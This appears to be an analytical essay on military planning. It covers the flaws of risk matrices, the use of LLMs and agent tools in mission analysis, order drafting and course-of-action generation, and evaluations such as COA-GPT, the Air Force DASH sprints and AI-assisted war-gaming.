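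Many risk tables assign numbers to the official words for probability and consequence, then multiply the numbers. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why this is invalid. An ordinal scale puts things in order without measuring how far apart they are. "Extreme" harm scored as 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as "Modest" harm scored as 2, just as the runner who finishes fourth in a race doesn't necessarily take twice as long as the runner who finishes second. Multiplication needs quantities for which "twice as much" has a meaning, such as dollars, tonnes or probabilities.

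The way a staff numbers its rating scales can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose a staff using four-level scales rates an attack on the port as Unlikely (2) and Extreme (4), and an attack on the city as Likely (3) and Major (3). The port scores 2 × 4 = 8 and the city 3 × 3 = 9, so the city looks riskier. Another staff agrees with all four verbal ratings but numbers the scales from the top down, so that 1 is the worst level and the lowest product is the greatest risk. The port now scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the city 2 × 2 = 4, so the port looks riskier.

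Real organisations use both conventions. *The risk of using risk matrices* reviewed 30 petroleum-engineering papers that recommend risk matrices as best practice and concluded that the method produces arbitrary decisions. A summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers lists three flaws that nobody had identified before, including rankings that reverse when the scoring convention changes.

Adding the scores doesn't solve the problem either. Wall reproduces a 2009 Army matrix that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4. He describes the formula as a product, but the printed scores are a weighted sum, with likelihood weighted at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6. In that matrix, a catastrophe that will almost never happen scores 2.8, and a negligible harm that is almost certain scores 2.6. Multiplying would reverse the order, giving the catastrophe 4 and the negligible harm 5. Wall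 found no stated reason for the weights.

A matrix can put risks in the wrong order even without any arithmetic. Krisper repeats an example about two fuel leaks, judged by an old US military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but a single ounce is negligible, so the first leak is rated Medium and the second High. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second. Ten pounds spilled at once might do more damage than a steady drip, but someone deciding which leak to repair first still needs the totals, which the ratings don't contain.

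In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the mathematician Tony Cox (2008) found that typical risk matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe, the matrices can lead to worse decisions than picking at random. That pattern is plausible in war, where a port might face small drones every night and a large missile attack once in the campaign.

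The Army may use a method like this partly because its risk doctrine began with accidents. In *Estimating and Depicting Risk during Large Scale Combat Operations*, Taylor (2019), then an Army major, traces the doctrine to the Gulf War of 1990–91, in which accidents caused 75% of the Army's losses and enemy action only 20%. The first manual followed in 1998. A rough table is probably good enough to remind a unit that tired drivers have accidents. Choosing which of three sites to leave open to an enemy is a different kind of problem, and Taylor concludes that the doctrine lacks the techniques for such decisions in large-scale combat.

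The critics disagree about the remedy. Krisper wants to abandon risk matrices for fully quantitative methods. Cox advises using them with caution and explaining the judgements inside them, and Taylor would adapt them to the operation. I think Krisper's position is too strong for a headquarters. He works on car safety, where engineers can often count failures, but nobody has data on how often this enemy attacks this port. Replacing "Unlikely" with "1% a day" can make a guess look like a measurement. Still, someone can challenge the figure and see what changes. A reasonable compromise is to use the labels to decide which risks deserve attention, but never to divide scarce forces according to the scores.

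### What software can still do

Software can still help set priorities in at least three ways without any input on what the commander values.

Software can discard dominated plans, meaning plans that another plan equals or beats on every count and beats on at least one. A person can check the plans for three sites by hand, but there are more than 47 billion ways to divide 40 batteries among 12 sites. Optimisation software can search these without listing them all. A staff could ask an LLM to set up the problem, but a solver should do the calculation, and a person should check the assumptions. For example, the even split was dominated when partial cover was worthless but was the best plan when partial cover helped, so a tool that wrongly assumed partial cover was worthless would have discarded the best plan before anyone saw it.

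Software can also find the value at which the best plan changes. With the port valued at 5 and the base at 4, the best all-or-nothing plan changes when the city's value passes 4. So the commander only needs to say whether losing the city would be worse than losing the base, not whether the city is worth 2 or 3.

The best choice also depends on how much protection partial cover gives. Suppose that one battery achieves nothing, and that two batteries give the port or the base some fraction of full protection. With the first officer's values, the even split wins if that fraction is above about 78%. With the second officer's values, it wins above about 57%. If specialists are confident that the true figure is 85%, both officers' values favor the even split and there is nothing left to argue about. At 40%, the officers have a real disagreement to take to the commander.

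This kind of test is called sensitivity analysis, and it long predates LLMs. A decision aid for division commanders ran one on an IBM 5100, a desktop computer from the 1970s, after scoring each COA on 24 factors. *Enhancing the military decision making process with a simple multi-attribute scoring heuristic* (2010) proposes giving commanders a similar analysis along with the comparison of COAs. AI tools could make the analysis quick enough for ordinary staffs to do routinely, which would probably help more than making the scores more precise.

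Finally, the planner can use the results to ask the commander a narrower question than "What is our priority for air defence?", which tends to get a vague answer. Both officers' preferred plans put three batteries at the port and the even split puts two there, so two can leave for the port today while the specialists finish their work on partial cover. If partial cover proves worthless, the planner can ask whether the commander would rather leave the air base or the city uncovered for 30 days, with roughly a one-in-four chance of an attack on it, and perhaps a higher chance if the enemy notices.

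## Use AI for mission analysis and for writing orders

Somebody has to notice that there aren't enough batteries before a planner can ask the commander which site to leave uncovered. That normally happens in mission analysis, when the staff works out what the order requires and what the force has. Much of this work is reading long documents and sorting their contents, which LLMs do well. Writing the order comes at the other end of the process, but it also largely involves putting existing material into a fixed format.

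### Load the documents and extract the tasks

The Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* divides mission analysis into 18 steps, most of which produce text. Early on, the staff identifies the unit's specified, implied and essential tasks. The higher headquarters' order states the specified tasks. Implied tasks are not in the order, but the unit must do them to accomplish the mission. Essential tasks are the specified or implied tasks that the mission can't succeed without, and they go into the mission statement.

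In the river crossing, the corps orders the division to put two brigades on the far bank by the third day. This is both a specified task and an essential one. Clearing mines from the roads to the river and controlling traffic on those roads are implied tasks, because the order doesn't mention them.

Park and colleagues note that an order usually contains the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks, so software can extract both from the text. Implied tasks are harder to identify because they also depend on the terrain, the enemy and doctrine. The planner should therefore load the whole order with its annexes, the relevant manuals, the commander's guidance and the current running estimates. With only the main order, an LLM can write a plausible list of implied tasks for river crossings in general, but the list won't account for local conditions such as a road that floods.

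The tool also has to find the constraints, which are actions that higher headquarters requires or forbids. Most are in the third paragraph of the order or in its annexes. But a commander may give one orally, and a map overlay may show an area where nobody is allowed to fire. A model that receives only text will miss both, so somebody has to write them down first. Kevin Gluck, a cognitive scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues describe a prototype agent that extracts constraints from planning guidance. In early comparisons, content written by their set of prototypes was often, but not always, comparable to human work. That is good enough for a first draft, but a person still has to read the order for constraints, because missing a single no-fire area could kill people.

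The instructions given to the model matter as much as the documents. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group of students at the Army's Command and General Staff College who had no intelligence officer and used Claude to help judge which of five plans an enemy was following. They loaded the scenario documents and templates for the products they wanted. They also told the model to cite its sources and to stop and ask when information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Noll and McConnell present these rules as a way to keep the model from flattering users or making things up, though they didn't measure the effect. A planner could also ask for the paragraph number behind every specified task and the reasoning behind every implied one, which would make both lists much quicker to check.

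### Draft the estimates and look for the shortage

The bridge shortage can be found only by comparing what the corps's order requires with what the division has. Suppose two brigades each need 120 metres of floating bridge, and the division owns 150 metres, of which 20 are under repair. The division needs 240 metres and has 130, so it is 110 short. A model that has only the order can't find this shortage, and a model with last week's equipment list, from before the 20 metres broke, will calculate a shortage of only 90 metres.

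The shortage belongs in the engineers' running estimate. An LLM can draft that too, but it may well copy the habit of giving commanders raw data, such as quantities of supplies, without any conclusion. Army trainers write that staffs often do this in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025). Army doctrine says that an estimate should contain conclusions and recommendations with the associated risk, but the common templates put them last. Shortfalls aren't on the doctrinal list of contents, although many staffs add them, according to The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022). An LLM could therefore follow the official list exactly and leave out the missing bridge.

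The planner should explicitly ask the AI tool for shortfalls and put the conclusion first. The commander can see what to decide from an entry such as "We can open one crossing site. Unless the corps sends 110 metres of bridge, one brigade will cross a day late," but not from "130 metres of bridge available." The planner should keep the figures available for anyone who wants to check them.

Noll and McConnell are also developing a chief-of-staff agent that assigns work to other agents in areas such as intelligence, supply and engineering. One of its standing instructions is to always have the supply agent check feasibility while planners develop courses of action (COAs). That's a good rule, but it would be better to apply it a step earlier, in mission analysis, before anyone designs a plan around equipment that isn't available.

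An assumption can also hide a shortage. If the draft includes the line "The corps will provide additional bridging", the division appears to have enough. *Military Decisionmaking Process* allows an assumption only if it is likely to be true and planning can't continue without it, and this one isn't likely to be true unless the corps has a bridge to spare. The handbook adds that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong. For example, a draft timeline that has both brigades crossing at dawn depends on a second bridge but doesn't mention it. The staff should ask the corps engineer whether a second bridge is available and prepare another plan in case it isn't.

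If the draft leaves out the shortage, the division first loses time. Suppose the crossing is in 72 hours and the nearest spare bridge is 40 hours away by road. The bridge must leave by hour 32. If the staff finds the shortage at hour 6, it has 26 hours to ask for the bridge and argue for it. If nobody notices, the division issues its order at hour 24 and the brigades spend 16 hours on their own plans. They may not discover the problem until hour 40, eight hours too late.

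The commander may also lose the chance to set the priority. Commanders issue their first intent and planning guidance during or soon after the mission analysis briefing. A commander who doesn't know about the shortage won't say which brigade should get the bridge, and the planners may then design three COAs that all need two bridges. Comparing the COAs won't expose the problem because they all share it.

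### Fourteen students against two

Military colleges are convenient places to test these tools because students can work with unclassified scenarios. War on the Rocks reports that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College have tried an LLM in several planning exercises. An experiment at the Army's college compared a staff of 14 students, who did mission analysis the usual way with minimal help from AI, to a team of two students who used AI agents. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Skyler Kepley, a student, describe the experiment in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

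The pair built four agents on Palantir Vantage, a data platform:

| Agent | What it worked from | What it produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | All the scenario documents, doctrine and the commander's guidance | Running estimates, tasks, shortfalls, constraints, assumptions and risks |
| Intelligence | The intelligence annex, the main order and intelligence doctrine | Descriptions of the terrain and the enemy, and a plan for collecting information |
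| Combined | The output of the first two agents | A timeline, problem statement, mission statement and proposed criteria for comparing COAs |
| Briefing | The finished products only | Slides |

The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so current models would probably do better. To avoid bias, the students used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the agents' instructions.

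The human staff took about 5 hours. The listed parts (4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal) add up to 5.5 hours, so the total probably leaves out the rehearsal. The pair took 2 hours, spending an hour setting up the agents and an hour generating the products.

The difference in labour is much larger than the difference in time. Fourteen people working for 5 hours takes 70 person-hours, while two people working for 2 hours takes 4, or about one-seventeenth as much. If the pair could reuse the agents for another mission, that mission might take only 2 person-hours.

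But the pair's two hours include no separate time for checking. If all 14 students had then spent two hours checking the pair's work, that would have added 28 person-hours, for a total of 32, which is still less than half of 70. But the elapsed time saved would have fallen from three hours to one. So agents like these may help a headquarters that is short of people more than one that is short of time.

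The experiment scored the AI briefing by how closely it matched the human one, with 100% for an exact match. The AI briefing scored 60% overall and 90% without the slides that relied heavily on visuals. Its intelligence products scored only 30%, because the agent described the terrain and the enemy's positions accurately but couldn't draw the maps. If the overall score is a simple average and the visual slides also scored about 30%, those slides made up half the briefing, since the average of 90 and 30 is 60. The same agents would have scored higher on a briefing with fewer maps.

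A more basic problem is that the scale treats the human briefing as the right answer. Weist and Kepley judged some of the AI text clearer than the students' text, but such a scale has no obvious way to reward that. It would also penalise the agents for correcting a human mistake. The article doesn't identify the scorers or indicate whether they knew which team had produced which briefing.

The AI briefing also had no risk assessments, even though the overall agent was supposed to list risks. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the instructions. The way the agents were linked may have made the omission harder to catch, because the briefing agent had no access to the original documents and couldn't restore what the others had dropped. A commander who received this briefing would have had a clear mission statement but no account of the risks. Better instructions would probably produce a risk section,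 but someone who has read the order would still have to check that the section contains the right risks.

The commander should also see the combined agent's proposed criteria for comparing COAs at this stage, before anyone has a favourite plan to protect.

The design can't show how much of the difference came from AI. There was only one team of each kind, so differences between the individual students may explain some of it. The teams also differed in size, and no pair worked without AI. Such a pair might have needed far fewer than 70 person-hours, since large teams spend a lot of time coordinating. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) used a stronger design, randomly assigning 30 participants to do intelligence analysis with or without an AI tool.

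The college experiment also stopped at mission analysis, so it couldn't show which briefing would have led to a better plan. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the concern that a well-organised AI draft may hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would have exposed by arguing, but reply that human review reduces this danger. That's plausible, but they didn't test it, and two reviewers may disagree less than 14 people who each defend a different part of the force.

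### Validate the analysis before the briefing

Each staff section should compare the original order with the part of the draft it would otherwise have written. For example, engineers check the bridge details and supply officers check the fuel figures. Checking takes time, but errors at this stage do a lot of damage because all later work builds on them.

The commander is a further check. Under the Army's process, commanders do their own mission analysis while the staff does the same, so they can assess the staff's work quickly. A commander who instead reads a summary from the AI tool the staff used is a much less independent check. If the tool missed the bridge, the staff and the commander will probably both miss it.

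When the staff and the tool disagree about what the evidence means, a sensible approach is to keep both assessments and compare them with later reports, as Noll and McConnell's students did. After 40 reports about the enemy, Claude put the chance of the main attack coming at one town at 60–65%, and at another at 30–35%. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the enemy's movement of heavy bridging equipment towards the second town. They let Claude continue with its own assessment rather than telling it to change its weighting. This kept a record of the disagreement, which a merged estimate would have hidden. Noll and McConnell don't say where the attack came, so the example isn't evidence that either side judges better.

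### Turn the spoken concept into a written order

The fullest public account of AI in a brigade's planning comes from three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, who wrote for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The brigade took its AI tools to an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army units practise against a mock enemy. It wrote three complete operation orders in roughly 23 hours each and left its battalions two-thirds of the available time. That implies at least 69 hours from receiving each mission to executing it, with 46 for the battalions.

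The brigade first used AI when the division's order arrived. A tool extracted the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines, and the staff sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. For mission analysis, a second tool turned the documents into a structured draft. The staff still validated the essential tasks, judged the assumptions and assessed the risks, but the operations officer went into the briefing with a working draft instead of notes.

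The staff then developed the course of action without AI. The plans officer worked out the concept at the map with the commander and the operations officer.

The third use came next, and the captains consider it the most important. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes, covering the terrain, routes, objectives and positions in sequence. The intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format. If that order also took 23 hours, the staff had about ten hours left to correct and finish it.

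This method has the right order, because people settle the concept before the model writes anything. But people describing a plan tend to say what will happen and forget to say what won't, which leaves the tool to fill the gaps. So the planner in the river crossing should say aloud who must wait and who accepted the delay: "The northern brigade gets the bridge. The southern brigade crosses a day later. The division commander has accepted that delay, and the corps commander has agreed to it." If the last sentence isn't true yet, the planner should say that too, and the draft should have a marked blank.

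Once the staff had a concept, they also used AI to draft further warning orders, timelines and synchronisation tables. The fifth use was to generate awkward questions about the plan. The brigade's executive officer, its second-in-command, asked a tool for weaknesses and took the questions to a staff meeting. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort broke through 30 minutes early. Planners could use the same method on shortages by asking what fails first if the bridge arrives six hours late.

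The brigade didn't use AI to determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation (the one that directly accomplishes the mission), authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The captains argue that these responsibilities belong to the commander by the nature of command, whatever the regulations allow. They recommend a looser rule to other brigades, which would let AI write the intent if a human explicitly validates it. The brigade's own practice seems safer, because a commander who edits a machine's statement of acceptable risk starts from an answer that nobody in the headquarters chose, and may change only the wording.

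It is unclear how much AI contributed to the 23 hours. The captains say that most brigade staffs are significantly slower, but they give no average, and no similar brigade planned without AI for comparison. They also took part in the work they describe. Some of the speed could have come from practice. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that staffs consistently do better at the training centres when they have practised the planning process beforehand, and a brigade with its own innovation officer may well have prepared more than most. The account is better evidence that a trained staff can fit AI into the process, with section chiefs who caught its errors before they reached the orders, than of how many hours AI saves.

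### Keep the products consistent

A plan changes many times before anyone executes it, and each change affects several documents. If the corps finds a second bridge that lets the southern brigade cross a day earlier, the staff has to change the timeline, the synchronisation table, the engineers' tasks, the fuel deliveries and the statement of accepted risk. The captains found that AI took over much of this updating, which let the staff spend more time judging whether the plan was any good.

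AI can also make inconsistency worse, because staff can produce new versions so easily. Five staff sections using separate chats could soon have five different crossing times. The captains recommend a single authoritative version of each product, version control, and a named person to validate each type of product. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these measures is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it.

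The planner should change the authoritative order first, then ask the tool to list every passage in the other products that depends on the change. The list should always include the statement of accepted risk, because the staff can easily update all the times and places but forget that the commander accepted the risk under different conditions. The named validators approve the corrections before the staff sends out the new version.

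The running estimates need the same treatment. The Company Leader complains that many staffs put them away after mission analysis. The trainers at the Center for Army Lessons Learned think that updating them once or twice a day for scheduled meetings is too slow for a large war. Suppose another 20 metres of the division's bridge breaks on the second day. The division now has 110 metres and can't open even one crossing site, because each needs 120. Software that compares the engineers' estimate with the order could flag this within minutes. The staff would then have to tell the division commander that neither brigade can cross as planned, and ask the corps again for a bridge.

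## Generate and compare courses of action

The 101st Airborne brigade that dictated its orders to an AI tool worked out its plan by hand, at the map. Other tools take a mission and a list of forces and write the courses of action (COAs) from which a commander chooses. Whoever writes the COAs has a lot of influence over which units go short of resources. If all three COAs give the only bridge to the northern brigade, choosing among them does not let the commander decide who gets it.

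### How COA-GPT builds an option

The best documented of these tools comes from the Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a system built on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. The model is now several generations old, but the steps are still a good guide to how such systems work:

1. Standing instructions tell the model that it assists a commander. They include a few sentences of doctrine, which list forms of manoeuvre such as envelopment and penetration, and the main types of attack and defence.
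2. The user adds the mission. In the test, this was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map.
3. The user describes the terrain in text, including the names and coordinates of four bridges. One version of the system also accepts a satellite image with the forces drawn on it.
4. A data file lists every unit on both sides, with its type and exact position.
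5. The model writes a COA, which consists of a name, a short description and one command for each friendly unit. A unit can either move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit.
6. Software draws the COA as arrows on a map. The user asks for changes in plain language, and the model rewrites it.
7. Once the user approves the COA, a simulator plays it out repeatedly and records a score and the losses on each side.

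Goecks and Waytowich tested this in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. The plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and it lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across. For each version of the system, the model wrote five courses of action, and the game ran each one ten times.

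Even without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT beat the earlier AI methods on average. One of those methods needed 112,000 simulated battles of training, whereas COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds. Two rounds of feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert's mean. It also lost more friendly units than the expert, perhaps because the expert could redirect units throughout the battle while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start.

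The feedback makes the result harder to interpret. Every COA received the same two scripted instructions, and the second supplied a large part of a plan by telling the model to send only the scout to one bridge and to split the ground force into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. The improvement shows that the model can follow a commander's directions, but some of the tactical thinking came from the person who wrote the script. The enemy was also easy to plan against because it defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

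Some newer systems test their plans against a more active opponent. *IFPV* (2026) uses a group of agents to draft plans and an adversarial simulation to check them. It reports 19.4% better mission success than an LLM that drafts a plan in one step, but that figure doesn't compare the system with human planners.

COA-GPT is still a research system. In July 2026 the laboratory took it to Project Convergence, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. According to DVIDS, the military's media service, leaders at several headquarters can now sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want, and researchers can swap its components without rebuilding the system. The laboratory has announced no measurements of plan quality from the trial. It plans to study how such tools change the work of a planning staff.

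In the StarCraft test, the model received the position of every enemy unit and an already analysed mission. A real staff has to work those things out from incomplete documents before it can write a COA. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested that earlier step with ten invented crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts. The best of 20 models met 62% of the requirements. Across the models, the pass rate was 58% for facts stated in a single document but only 33% for judgements that the model had to infer. The pass rate was 41% for requirements about the forces available and what they could do, which matter most when resources are short. Six failures in ten were omissions, which are hard to spot because the text contains no wrong sentence. The benchmark includes no briefs written by people, so it can't show whether a human staff would do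 better. Most of its creators work for Scale AI, which sells planning tools and so had little reason to make the models look bad.

### The Air Force's sprints

The Air Force ran the largest public comparison of people and machines in Las Vegas in 2025, a series of three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, teams of software developers had about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. A follow-up in 2026, called MASH, combined the three parts.

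| Experiment | Job given to the tools | Speed and volume | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List the actions possible against a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Officially similar to people's |
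| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build whole COAs for a battle problem | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three jobs in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time one used to take, by one captain's account | No figure in the first accounts |

DASH-1 had the clearest design. Crews worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The unaided run always came first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A better design would have had half the crews start with the software.

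The accounts of DASH-2 are harder to reconcile. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that the machine's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for which sensors work in which weather.

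Both accounts could be true. Suppose that people and software each get 80% of their options right. On average, three options from people would include 0.6 flawed ones, and ten from software would include two. At the same accuracy, the software would give the commander more than three times as many flawed options, and it takes an expert to notice the flaws.

The volume of solutions makes invalid ones harder to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War says that in one case, a single correction to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. If 90% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 600 are not, and an officer who spent 30 seconds checking each solution would need 50 hours to find them.

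Even the size of the speed advantage depends on how it is calculated. Producing ten options in 8 seconds rather than three in 16 minutes is 120 times faster for the whole batch and 400 times faster per option. Breaking Defense used the per-option figure. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at 16 times. Any of these would be a big improvement, but none includes 50 hours of checking.

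### Why the best tool scored 97%

In DASH-3, US, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from six companies and one military software team on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's.

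Ohlund explained the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, gave the crews an hour, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, but the people often forgot or misremembered the figures, so DASH-3 was partly a memory test. The organisers could usefully have given some crews an ordinary searchable table of the same data for comparison, which might have closed part of the gap between people and software without AI.

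The company behind the winning tool had also cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% therefore reflects both the tool and that preparation. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this work as stocks, weather and the enemy changed. In DASH-3, people added the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it.

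The Air Force compared the best of seven teams with the human average, which favours the software. If all seven tools were really 90% reliable and evaluators judged 30 options from each, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool scored 97% or better by luck. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but a headquarters that buys one of these tools should expect less than the winner's score. One of the operators, 1st Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

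The 2026 results so far add little on accuracy. In MASH, Air Force and Space Force operators used tools from different companies, linked by government software. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (2026), Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed in July, though early trends again showed faster decisions and more options. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force held another DASH that month, also with a joint crew. The 97% viability figure remains a single result, obtained under unusual conditions, until the Air Force publishes viability figures from a second experiment.

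### What "viable" leaves out

The public accounts of DASH-3 don't define "viable" or give the number of options the evaluators judged. The standing instructions for COA-GPT list four tests that Army planners commonly apply to a COA, which may indicate what "viable" covers. A COA is suitable if it would accomplish the mission. It is feasible if the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources available. It is acceptable if the advantage gained justifies the cost and risk, and distinguishable if it differs significantly from the other COAs.

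Software can check much of a COA's feasibility by calculation, such as whether an aircraft has the fuel to reach its target. But somebody has to judge whether the COA is acceptable, because that depends on how much the advantage is worth. If the DASH-3 evaluators counted a COA as viable whenever it would work, a high score is weak evidence that a commander should want it.

In an invented example, an air headquarters has 12 long-range missiles and expects no more for a month. An enemy patrol boat is approaching a disabled friendly ship. An AI tool proposes sinking the boat with eight missiles. The aircraft have enough fuel, the missiles have enough range, and the plan would almost certainly succeed. But next week the headquarters will need ten missiles to destroy the radars that protect its main target, and this plan would leave only four. Alternatively, two fighters could stay over the ship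 for six hours while a tug tows it away. This would be slower and less certain to succeed, but it would leave all 12 missiles for the radars.

If the evaluators look only at the patrol boat, the missile plan may well score higher. That score leaves out what the same missiles could do later. A tool can compare the two uses if it has the stock figures and a forecast of later needs, but the commander has to decide how much risk to the ship to accept in order to save missiles for next week's attack.

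Judging options one at a time also hides conflicts between them. Suppose a headquarters has ten problems and a tool finds a workable answer to each. Every answer needs two tanker aircraft at the same time, but only 12 tankers are available. The tool scores 100% because each option is feasible on its own, yet the headquarters can carry out only six of them and must decide which four problems will wait.

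A COA may also depend on forces that another command controls. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a cyber or space operation and can only package it for a general who has that authority. If a COA relies on another command's cyber unit, the tool should mark that support as a request until the command agrees, and the staff should know how the plan would change if the command refuses.

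### Three hundred ways to hit one target

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, a number that a tool can reach by varying the details of a single plan. Four types of aircraft, five weapons, three routes and five take-off times make 4 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 300 combinations, all of which attack the same target on the same day.

Some of that variety is useful. Ohlund's example is a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own dangers and needs for refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. If the enemy moves a missile battery, a crew that has planned several routes can switch quickly. For a commander setting priorities, though, two options differ only if they change who gets the scarce resource, who waits, or who carries the risk.

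The way a tool builds its options can limit this kind of difference. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the method in MASH. The first tool recommends actions against a target. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action. The third takes the top match, adds the support it needs, such as escorts or jamming, and then does the same for the next match on the list. This is a sensible way to plan an attack, but because every option starts with an action against the target, the option of leaving it alone and saving the aircraft for tomorrow may never appear unless a person adds it.

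The StarCraft test doesn't show much about variety either. The test prompt was for one COA at a time, and the scores measured how well each COA performed, not how much they differed. COA-GPT does instruct the model to explain why its COAs are distinguishable, but the model's own explanation is weak evidence that they are.

A better method is to sort the options by what they do with the scarce resource and keep the strongest in each group. In the river crossing, the groups might be:

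- the northern brigade gets the bridge and the southern brigade crosses a day later
- the southern brigade gets the bridge and the northern brigade crosses a day later
- both brigades use the same site, one behind the other
- the division waits for another bridge from the corps

If a tool writes 40 courses of action and 38 are in the first group, the staff has explored only one idea well and should ask for more in the other groups. Some groups will prove unworkable. The staff should still tell the commander why, since the commander or the corps may be able to remove the obstacle.

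### Ranking options by the commander's intent

In DASH-2, two companies' tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, according to Collins. That seems like the right standard, but a statement of intent is short and usually leaves out how much the commander would give up for each goal.

Suppose the commander's intent is "Keep the port open and preserve the force for the next phase." One option has a 90% chance of keeping the port open and uses eight missiles. Another has a 75% chance and uses three. Both fit the intent. To rank them, the tool must assume whether the extra 15 percentage points are worth five more missiles, because the commander never said. That assumption largely decides the result, as the weights do in a decision matrix, and perhaps nobody in the headquarters chose it.

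A planner can check for this by asking the tool to quote the words in the intent that put the first option above the second. If it can't, the intent doesn't favor either option, and the planner should take the choice to the commander with the missile figures. The planner can also reverse the two halves of the sentence and run the ranking again. A commander who writes "preserve the force and keep the port open" probably means the same thing, so if the order of the options changes, the ranking depends on the order of the phrases.

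Another difficulty is that commanders first write their intent before anyone knows what each option will require. A commander who asked for the port to stay open "at all costs" may reconsider on learning that this would use most of the missiles, but an automatic ranking is still based on the original statement.

### War-gaming with a language model

Army trainers often see division staffs skip the war game, so even an imperfect one could be an improvement if it is quick enough for staffs to run. On 30 November 2026, a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform military war games (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). The Army's Command and General Staff College has already tried using AI in war games with students.

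In the larger exercise, on 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 students planned a campaign in the Pacific against a major power. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by instructors and students who took part, describes each turn. The students filled in a standard table with what every unit would do, where and why. An AI agent given the scenario, doctrine and tables of missile effects then described the enemy's response, the losses and the remaining fuel. The officers spent about a minute checking and correcting the result before the next turn.

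The groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. If nine is the combined total for both groups, each played only four or five turns, which is still a clear improvement. The article equates the nine turns with 900 manual ones because the agent ran hundreds of random trials within each turn. That comparison is too generous, because repeating a turn with different luck shows how much the result might vary but doesn't test a new decision by either side.

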